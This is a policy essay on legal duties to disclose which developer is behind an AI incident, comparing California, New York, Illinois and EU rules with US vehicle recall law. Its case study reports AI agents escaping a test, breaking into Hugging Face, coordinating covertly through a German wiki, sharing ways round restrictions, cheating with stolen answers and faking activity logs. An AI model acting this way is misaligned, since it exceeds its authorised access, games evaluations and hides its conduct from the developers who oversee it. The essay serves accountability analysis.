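# Mandatory developer disclosure after AI incidents: lessons from product recall law

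## How the company behind an AI incident can stay unknown

An identification duty is a legal duty to say which company made or operated the system involved in an incident. Most manufactured goods, such as cars and toys, carry their maker's name, and product recall law obliges the maker to warn owners and remedy an unsafe product. With AI systems, the company that trained the model (the developer) is often not the person or organisation that put it to use (the deployer), and the output, such as a paragraph of text or a burst of web traffic, usually carries neither name. AI agents are models that carry out tasks such as browsing and running code with little supervision. In the summer of 2026, agents caused trouble on two websites, and the people running those sites did not know for certain whose agents they were.

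### Hugging Face and DseWiki

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The company's own security team noticed the intrusion, stopped it and told the police. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July. By then the company had reviewed more than 17,000 recorded actions and could say that an autonomous system had run the whole attack, but not which model was behind it. It considered two possibilities, both of which were wrong: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

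The agents belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which had been testing how well its models could hack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. OpenAI did not at first connect its agents to the breach. According to its later technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd behaviour inside OpenAI's own network, but nobody linked it to the breach. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators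 had found the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face therefore learned who was responsible on 20 July, and the public learned on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, US state law arguably did not require even that announcement.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to a hacking evaluation and advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI has since conceded that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

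The other case took much longer to become public. DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, some 25 years old and nearly dormant. Willison (2026) gives the chronology in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and started posting on DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and began removing the pages. About 13,000 edits followed in the week from 16 June, and the activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst of edits on 1 and 2 July. The agents used the site as a message board to swap answers to test questions and advice on getting round restrictions. A Reuters story published by CP24, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), puts the total at more than 15,000 edits, while Benton’s *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked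 a German wiki* puts it at more than 18,000 posts.

All of this was on the open web. Outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found it in late August while searching for stray agents and published their findings on 4 September. Three clues suggested that the agents belonged to OpenAI. About half had given themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher", much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly afterwards. This was good circumstantial evidence, though anyone could have entered those names on the wiki. OpenAI confirmed the link on 5 September.

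It is less clear when OpenAI itself found out. Reuters' sources said officials had known for weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped soon after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If they are right, someone at OpenAI could have told the moderator in June, more than ten weeks before the public heard. OpenAI did not say in its statement when it learned of the episode, and neither Nolan nor Benton mentions any message from the company to the people who ran the wiki.

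The two cases may differ partly because OpenAI classified them differently. According to *OpenAI підтверджує «інцидент у вікі» з захопленням німецького форуму* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the company's 5 September post, OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face case as a conventional security incident but regarded the wiki case as misalignment, meaning that a model had pursued aims its makers did not intend. Until then, it had treated misalignment mostly as a subject for research papers. Volunteers soon found similar traces on other sites (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026; Fortune, 2026). In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, described agents on its own servers that it attributed to OpenAI. It too had found them without the company's help, according to *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026).

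### The model supply chain

OpenAI had built these agents and was running them itself, so there was only one company to name, but most AI products involve several. Suppose a customer asks the chat assistant on a pharmacy's website whether two medicines are safe together, gets a wrong answer and falls ill. The pharmacy (the deployer) rents the assistant from a software firm (the product maker), which built it on another company's foundation model, a model trained for many uses that other companies build products on. The company that trained the model is the developer. Another company (the modifier) may have adapted the model to medical questions, and a cloud provider (the host) runs it on its computers. Together these companies form the model supply chain, and the customer has seen only the pharmacy's name.

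Each of these companies has only part of the information. The pharmacy can find out what the assistant answered, but perhaps not which model produced the answer. The developer may have a record of the exchange but not know that anyone fell ill. If the model is open-weight, the developer may have no record at all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that signs of AI incidents are generally spread across cloud providers, partner companies and downstream developers, and that no single company can see them all. Automated monitoring does not catch everything either. The paper cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

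### Reporting, identifying and recalling

Reporting an incident, identifying the company and recalling the product can happen separately, though discussions of these cases tend to treat them as one act. A victim can report an incident without knowing who caused it, as Hugging Face did on 16 July. OpenAI identified the system as its own to Hugging Face on 20 July and to the public a day later. A recall means notifying the owners of an unsafe product and repairing, replacing, refunding or withdrawing it. Nothing quite like that happened here, since the model mainly responsible was a research prototype with no outside customers. The nearest equivalent came on 25 July, when OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, remained on sale in a version with the safeguards that OpenAI had removed for the test.

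In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, compared the Hugging Face breach with an outbreak of a foodborne parasite. In that outbreak, a Californian company was named and withdrew its lettuce indefinitely while the authorities were still trying to confirm the source. In OpenAI's case the cause was certain, and Calvin was troubled that the company could not promise that such a breach would not happen again.

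It also matters who receives the developer's name, because different people need it for different purposes. A regulator can connect a complaint about a pharmacy with one about a bank if it knows that both involved the same model. The injured customer needs somebody to question and perhaps to sue. Other companies in the supply chain need to know whether their own products share the fault. After the July breach, OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had exploited to the software company concerned, and said it was contacting the owners of other services on which agents had used exposed accounts. The public can decide what to use and what to demand of lawmakers, and can also help analyze the incident. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts, academics and employees of rival companies with many of the best questions about the breach, and those people could ask them only because the facts were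 public.

Reporting an incident to one audience does not inform the others. Under California's law, reports go to a state emergency office, which KQED points out is not the same as informing the public. In the DseWiki case, the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had a report from OpenAI but would not say when the report had arrived. US congressman Pat Ryan complained that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked, after the July breach, whether it knew of similar cases.

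### What public incident databases record

Someone with no access to a regulator's files can turn to a public incident database. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect press reports of AI failures that members of the public submit. Each entry has separate fields for the developer and the deployer. The editors' guide defines the developer as whoever produced "either the parts or the whole" of the system. In the pharmacy example, the developer field could therefore list the company that trained the model, the one that adapted it and the software firm, without showing which did what.

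The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page on the wiki episode lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer, based on three reports. It also lists the placeholders "AI agent system developers" and "AI agent system deployers", as though other companies might have been involved. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries of news stories, including at least three entries on the same wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* classifies the industry, the type of harm and the system's task, but has no field for the developer or deployer, so OpenAI's name appears only in the title and summary. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023 and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination*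 (2026) dates it to spring 2024, both of which are wrong by years.

These databases can name a company only after a journalist, a researcher or the company itself has done so. Before 4 September, editors had no press report on DseWiki to file.

### Who responds after an AI harm

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used the AI Incident Database to study what happens once an incident is public. Their March 2025 copy contained 962 incidents and 4,743 press reports. They sorted every incident by the kind of people it harmed, by whether the database listed a developer and a deployer, and by whether the two were the same. They then read the 48 incidents in which editors had tagged at least one report as a "response", meaning a public official statement from a company or person allegedly responsible, and compared similar incidents with and without responses.

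In almost 45% of incidents, one organisation was both developer and deployer. In 9.4%, the database named neither a developer nor a deployer, and four fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes, which people can post under a false name. The problem was worse for people who encountered an AI system while doing something else, such as applying for a job. In 32% of those incidents, nobody could identify the developer. These figures probably understate the problem, because the database depends on the English-language press, and a failure at a famous company is easier to report than one involving a system with no known maker.

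Official responses were very rare. Of the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses, only five met the database's own definition. Many of the rest recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators. Others quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame someone else in the supply chain. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running articles by invented, AI-generated authors, its publisher said an outside company had supplied the articles. When a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer replied that customers could adjust the model.

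The paper concludes that having an identifiable company does not bring more accountability. Incidents with a single developer-deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses, while incidents with no known party made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with responses. The second comparison is weaker evidence because it rests on about 14 incidents and because, where no company was known, the responses had to come from other people. One of these incidents, the circulation of fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school, has 21 tagged responses, which record parents organising, a police investigation and calls for new laws. These responses show public anger, but they don't show that a company's name would have been useless to the parents or the police. The first comparison does give some reason to doubt that a name is enough, because the companies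 in those incidents were known and still mostly did not respond.

Richards and colleagues also found, tentatively, that organisations get better answers than individuals. Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation, whereas it published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages. The events of 2026 fit this pattern, though two cases are weak evidence. Hugging Face, which had a security team and a commercial relationship with OpenAI, got its answer within days, while the wiki's moderator was left deleting pages.

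A disclosure law must specify who reports. Hugging Face could describe the attack, but only OpenAI could name the company behind it, and in a longer chain the deployer, the product maker and the developer might each expect another to report. The law must also define what triggers a report, which could be an injury, a fault that has not yet hurt anyone, or a model's escape from a test. It cannot leave companies to decide whether an event is a security incident or a research finding. It must specify who receives the report, because a regulator may withhold a name that an injured person needs. Finally, it must specify whether the report names only the company or also the model, its version and whoever was running it. OpenAI named itself and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but it gave no name for the prototype, and its technical report calls one of the outside companies whose service the agents used "Organization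 1".

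## What AI law now requires after an incident

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each enacted a duty to report AI incidents to the authorities. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, although bills are before Congress. When OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki and broke into Hugging Face, only California's law and the EU's rules for the most capable models were in force.

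### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes its aim as producing evidence about AI risks for later lawmaking. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check those disclosures. Incident reports are one source of that evidence.

Frontier developers must report incidents. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to a comparison of the frontier AI laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large frontier developers and have further duties. Companies that only deploy a frontier model, or build products on it, do not have to report.

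A frontier developer must report four kinds of event, which the law calls critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, and the event meets two further conditions, discussed below.

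A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also arise through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, through a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI system commits by itself, or through an AI system escaping control.

The case of the pharmacy customer who fell ill after a chat assistant's wrong answer would not fit any of the four categories. Nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it, and one illness does not count as a catastrophe. California would not require the developer to report the incident, even if the developer knew exactly what had happened.

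The law's reporting section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

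A developer that files a report identifies itself to the office, but the list does not expressly require it to give the model's name or version, the product built on the model, the deployer or the victim. Arnold and Llerena expect such reports to leave most of the important questions about the Hugging Face breach unanswered, including how quickly OpenAI alerted the affected parties.

Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Hugging Face could in principle have used the portal in July, but it would have struggled to explain why the event qualified, as the form requires. The explanation may depend on whether a model deceived its developer, and Hugging Face did not yet know who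 the developer was.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the office need not release them to a journalist or a victim who asks. The office and the state attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. From January 2027 the office must also produce an annual summary for the legislature and the governor. The law requires this summary to be anonymised and aggregated, so it will not name the companies.

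A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but METR describes the penalty as applying only to large developers.

### The Hugging Face breach under California law

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, applied this definition to the Hugging Face breach in July. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so the first three categories did not apply. The fourth requires an event to meet three conditions.

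First, the model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done this, because they bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. But the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions. The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when the independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Faking a log looks much more like deception than breaking out of a test environment does.

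Second, the deception must have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was evaluating its agents at the time, but it was measuring their hacking skills in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena knew of no sign that OpenAI had designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company, so they think the breach arguably meets this condition.

Third, the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. Better hacking skills can make an agent more dangerous, but so can most improvements in AI, and this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. The emergency office could have decided that the breach met the condition anyway, because the law's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks that AI systems carry out by themselves, and about 700 agents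 had just joined one. Much depends on how large an increase in risk must be to count as "material".

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer needs to know all this before it has to report anything. Finding out whether a model was deceptive, or what an incident implies about future risk, often takes an investigation, which a report is supposed to help start. In the case of the faked logs, for example, the independent findings came out about a month after OpenAI had identified its agents, and only because OpenAI had chosen to let outsiders investigate.

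The state had already taken a position at a legislative hearing on 10 August, where Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office separately told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is a good reason to exclude ordinary security failures, such as the theft of an AI company's customer records, but a weaker reason to exclude the Hugging Face breach, in which the AI models were the attackers.

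According to Mission Local, the law also did not cover the DseWiki episode or the cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027, outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies have had nothing to report or have failed to report.

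Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and SB 53 was the compromise that followed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but, since the breach, has called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. They define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so an event like the Hugging Face breach would raise the same doubts under these laws. The main difference is that developers must report within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. Both laws keep California's 24-hour limit for imminent danger to life.

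New York's deadline may also be harder to put off. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* starts the 72 hours when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's law refers only to "discovering" the incident. If the Hugging Face breach had qualified, and OpenAI's discovery were dated to 20 July, when its investigators found the stolen credentials, the Californian deadline would have been 4 August and a 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July. But OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May, and under New York's wording a regulator could ask whether those were already enough for a reasonable belief.

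New York's reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services and contain the same four items as California's. They are also exempt from public records requests. The office may share them with other government bodies, and from 2028 it must produce its own anonymised annual summary.

Both states allow their offices to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, if one is created. New York would still require the developer to send it a copy of each report, but California could accept a federal rule under which it received none.

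METR gives the main differences in Illinois. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement before it operates a frontier model in the state, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without one. Illinois will know from these statements which large developers are active there, but not which of them was behind a particular incident. From 2028, large developers must pay for an annual independent audit and publish a summary of it. The auditor checks whether the company followed the required procedures, but does not judge whether its models are safe.

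In Illinois, a company's name may also become public through its employees. The law forbids retaliation against employees who disclose violations in good faith, and this provision does not specify whom they may tell. METR suggests that it could therefore protect an employee who went to the press.

### The EU's duty for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 73 to companies that supply AI systems for high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Both refer to "serious incidents". The definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

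- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition covers many more everyday accidents than California's does. If the pharmacy customer became seriously ill, that single case would qualify, even if its link to the chat assistant was indirect.

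Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities. In practice these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can make exceptions in both directions. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, paragraph 1(c), the developer must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

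The Act does not say how many days "undue delay" allows. The deadlines come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show compliance in some other way. The final text, which Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces on an unofficial site, sets four limits for the first report:

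- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

Each period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that never hears about the pharmacy customer therefore never has to report the illness. To reduce this problem, the code requires signatories to look for incidents in the press, on social media and in incident databases, and to make it easier for users, product makers and other outsiders to report to them or to the authorities.

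The first report must give the dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any recommendations for the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the company must provide an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days after it is resolved, the company must submit a final report that adds an analysis of the causes and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. A European regulator should therefore learn which model was involved and who was harmed, neither of which California's law expressly requires companies to report.

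In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Its fields follow the list in the code. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission does not regard filing a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm is not sure that this principle will hold in practice. It would also expect the form to have a field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

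### What counts as a serious incident

The events of 2026 exposed two weaknesses in the European rules, one of which is that the definition depends on harm. As The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the DseWiki episode. If a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend but causes no concrete harm, it is unclear whether any deadline applies.

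The code's five-day limit for reporting cyberattacks seems to cover the Hugging Face breach, but the Act does not list cybersecurity breaches among the four outcomes that define a serious incident. Under the code, the Act's definitions take precedence over the code's own wording. A company could therefore argue that a breach is a serious incident only if it also leads to one of the four outcomes, such as serious harm to property. A regulator could reply that a separate deadline for cyberattacks would make little sense if companies did not have to report them. OpenAI has signed the code, so it has at least committed itself to reporting the events on the code's list.

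Article 55's other weakness is that it may not cover models still under development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, interprets this to mean that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased prototype.

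Other official texts suggest a wider duty. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page reproduces an introductory passage of the Act, which says a developer should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The code likewise covers a model's entire lifecycle. But recitals help interpret a law and cannot create duties by themselves, and the code can only help companies comply with duties the Act already imposes.

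The Commission has also explained when internal use counts as putting a model on the market. Its questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), say that a model normally counts as being on the market if a company builds it into its own AI system and then supplies that system or puts it into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* mentions internal processes that affect the rights of people in the Union. This supports a broad reading, though a prototype under test on its developer's own computers may not be a system that anyone has put into service.

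The exclusion is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was already selling a version of it. OpenAI could still argue that the tested version, which had its safeguards switched off, was a research version. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not settle this, because it expressly leaves out the reporting duty for these models.

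### OpenAI's report on DseWiki

The Commission has publicly confirmed receiving only one incident report from OpenAI, which concerns DseWiki. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was looking into the episode, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*. The Next Web reported that he also said such reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

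The Commission has not given the filing date, so outsiders cannot tell whether the report was on time. If OpenAI employees found the agents by 22 June, as the outside researchers inferred, a five-day limit would have expired by 27 June and a fifteen-day limit by 7 July.

Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which duty the report was meant to fulfil. OpenAI may have concluded that the law required it, or may have filed it as a precaution. The Next Web notes that neither has publicly addressed whether the agents ran on models that were on the market. The filing therefore does not show that Article 55 covers an episode like this one.

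### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying incomplete information is one ground for a fine. The Commission also has powers over whether a model may stay on the market.

In October the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiry on 14 October, after Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had disclosed it at a summit in Dublin. The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised entry into the systems of three other organisations during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026),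 a summary of the Euronews report, the AI Office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson publicly confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. It wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

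Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers doubt the Act covers the incidents because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would breach a different part of Article 55 from the duty to report. An investigation on this basis could settle whether the Act covers models under test, but leave open what counts as a serious incident and how soon a company must report one.

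### High-risk systems under Article 73

Article 73 is closer to ordinary product safety law because it applies to a finished AI system in use. The duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. If the pharmacy's chat assistant counted as high-risk, the provider would normally be the software firm that sold it, not the company that trained the underlying model.

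According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority, a national product safety regulator, in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. At the latest, it must report within a set number of days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 15 days in most cases, ten days for a death, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several countries.

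The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must immediately inform the Commission of every serious incident.

*EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the provider's obligations pass to the deployer if the deployer cannot reach the provider, including when it gets no answer within 24 hours. The pharmacy could then have to report the incident itself, perhaps without knowing which model the assistant used. Article 73 does not list what a report must contain, so it does not itself require either company to name the developer of the underlying model.

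Providers of AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of medical devices, have to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations under Article 73. The same applies to certain other high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law.

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed it. Until it takes effect, Article 55 is the only one of the Act's two incident-reporting duties that applies, and it covers only developers of the most capable models.

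### What the victim learns

The laws differ on who must report, when, to whom and what the report must include, but all of them require reporting to public authorities.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | State emergency office; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved |
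| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developer | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developer | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Date and brief summary, at least |
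| EU, Article 55 and code of practice | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Model, victim, harm, chain of events, evidence and response |
| EU, Article 73 (postponed) | Provider of a high-risk system, or sometimes its deployer | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Not listed in the article |

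None of these duties clearly requires a developer to tell the victim that its system was involved. The reporting sections of the California and New York laws mention only public bodies as recipients, as do Articles 55 and 73 and the code of practice. METR likewise lists only public authorities for Illinois. Even the 24-hour rule, which applies when someone's life may be in danger, requires the developer to warn an authority but not the person at risk.

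These provisions also do not require the authority to pass the name on. In California and New York, the agency may share a report with other parts of government, but the laws do not list victims among the recipients. In the EU, Article 55 applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to whatever the AI Office obtains. The introduction to the code summarises those rules as requiring recipients to protect confidential information, particularly intellectual property and trade secrets. The rules evidently do not make every report secret, since the Commission confirmed that it had one from OpenAI, although the public already knew by then that the agents were OpenAI's.

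Article 73 comes closest to protecting the injured person's interests. When an incident involves fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform the public bodies that protect those rights. Such a body might take up the case of someone a recruitment system unlawfully rejected, but the article does not require anyone to tell that person who made the system. An injured person may learn more by suing, with the help of the EU's product liability law.

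The confidentiality rules in these provisions apply to the authorities that receive the reports, and the reporting duties do not stop a developer from contacting a victim directly. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face directly on 20 July, although California's emergency office later said the breach was not reportable.

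## The case for naming the company in public, as vehicle recalls do

American law requires a carmaker that finds a safety defect to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, write to the owners and fix the fault free of charge. NHTSA publishes the report with the company's name at the top. People who want AI companies named in public can therefore cite the recall system as a precedent. Its main provisions date from 1974, and NHTSA now applies them to software that drives cars.

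### From defect to free repair

NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information* (2007) explains that a manufacturer must act once it learns of a defect and decides that the defect affects safety, even if the regulator has never heard of the problem. NHTSA can also investigate on its own and order a recall, but it must first hear the manufacturer's side, and the manufacturer can then fight the order in court. In a 2021 article for the National Association of Attorneys General, Patrick Furbush notes that NHTSA therefore relies mainly on recalls that manufacturers agree to carry out.

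The manufacturer has five working days from its decision to file a defect report. The regulation, 49 CFR Part 573, appears in NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) and requires these details:

- the full name of the manufacturer and of any brand owner
- the make, model, model year and production dates of the affected vehicles, with an explanation of how the manufacturer decided which vehicles to include and how they differ from similar ones it left out
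- the number of vehicles that may have the defect, and the estimated percentage that do
- a description of the defect and of the risk it creates
- a chronology of the main events behind the decision, with a summary of warranty claims and reports from the field and the dates on which the company received them
- the remedy, a plan to repay owners who have already paid for a repair, and the dates for notifying owners and dealers
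- copies of the notices and bulletins about the defect that the company sends out.

If the defect is in another company's part, the report names that company too. If the vehicle breaches a federal safety standard, the report includes test results instead of the chronology. The first report must at least name the manufacturer, identify the products and describe the defect and its risk. The other details can follow within five working days after the manufacturer confirms them. The same deadline applies when new information changes the list of affected products, their number, the remedy or the notification dates.

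No AI reporting duty now in force is as clear as the vehicle recall rule in requiring a company to say when it first had reason to worry. In the DseWiki case, a public chronology would have had to give the date OpenAI found out. The vehicle rule might not have covered the case, however, because it applies only to products that have left the manufacturer's direct control. A prototype being tested in a laboratory is arguably still under that control, although agents editing somebody else's website are close to being outside it.

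The manufacturer must then write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days of filing the report, using state registration records to find their addresses (NHTSA, 2022). If no remedy is ready, it must write again when there is one. Dealers are notified sooner when the threat is immediate and substantial, normally within three business days, and they may not hand over a new vehicle with the defect until it is fixed.

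NHTSA's *Notification pursuant to a manufacturer's decision* largely fixes the wording of the letter. It must open with "IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL" and a sentence in which the manufacturer, by name, says it has decided that a safety defect exists. The letter must also describe the malfunction, the conditions that can cause it, the danger, any precautions to take before the repair, and how to complain to NHTSA if the repair does not happen. NHTSA sees a draft at least five business days before the letters go out. The manufacturer may not suggest in the letter that there is no defect or that the defect is unrelated to safety.

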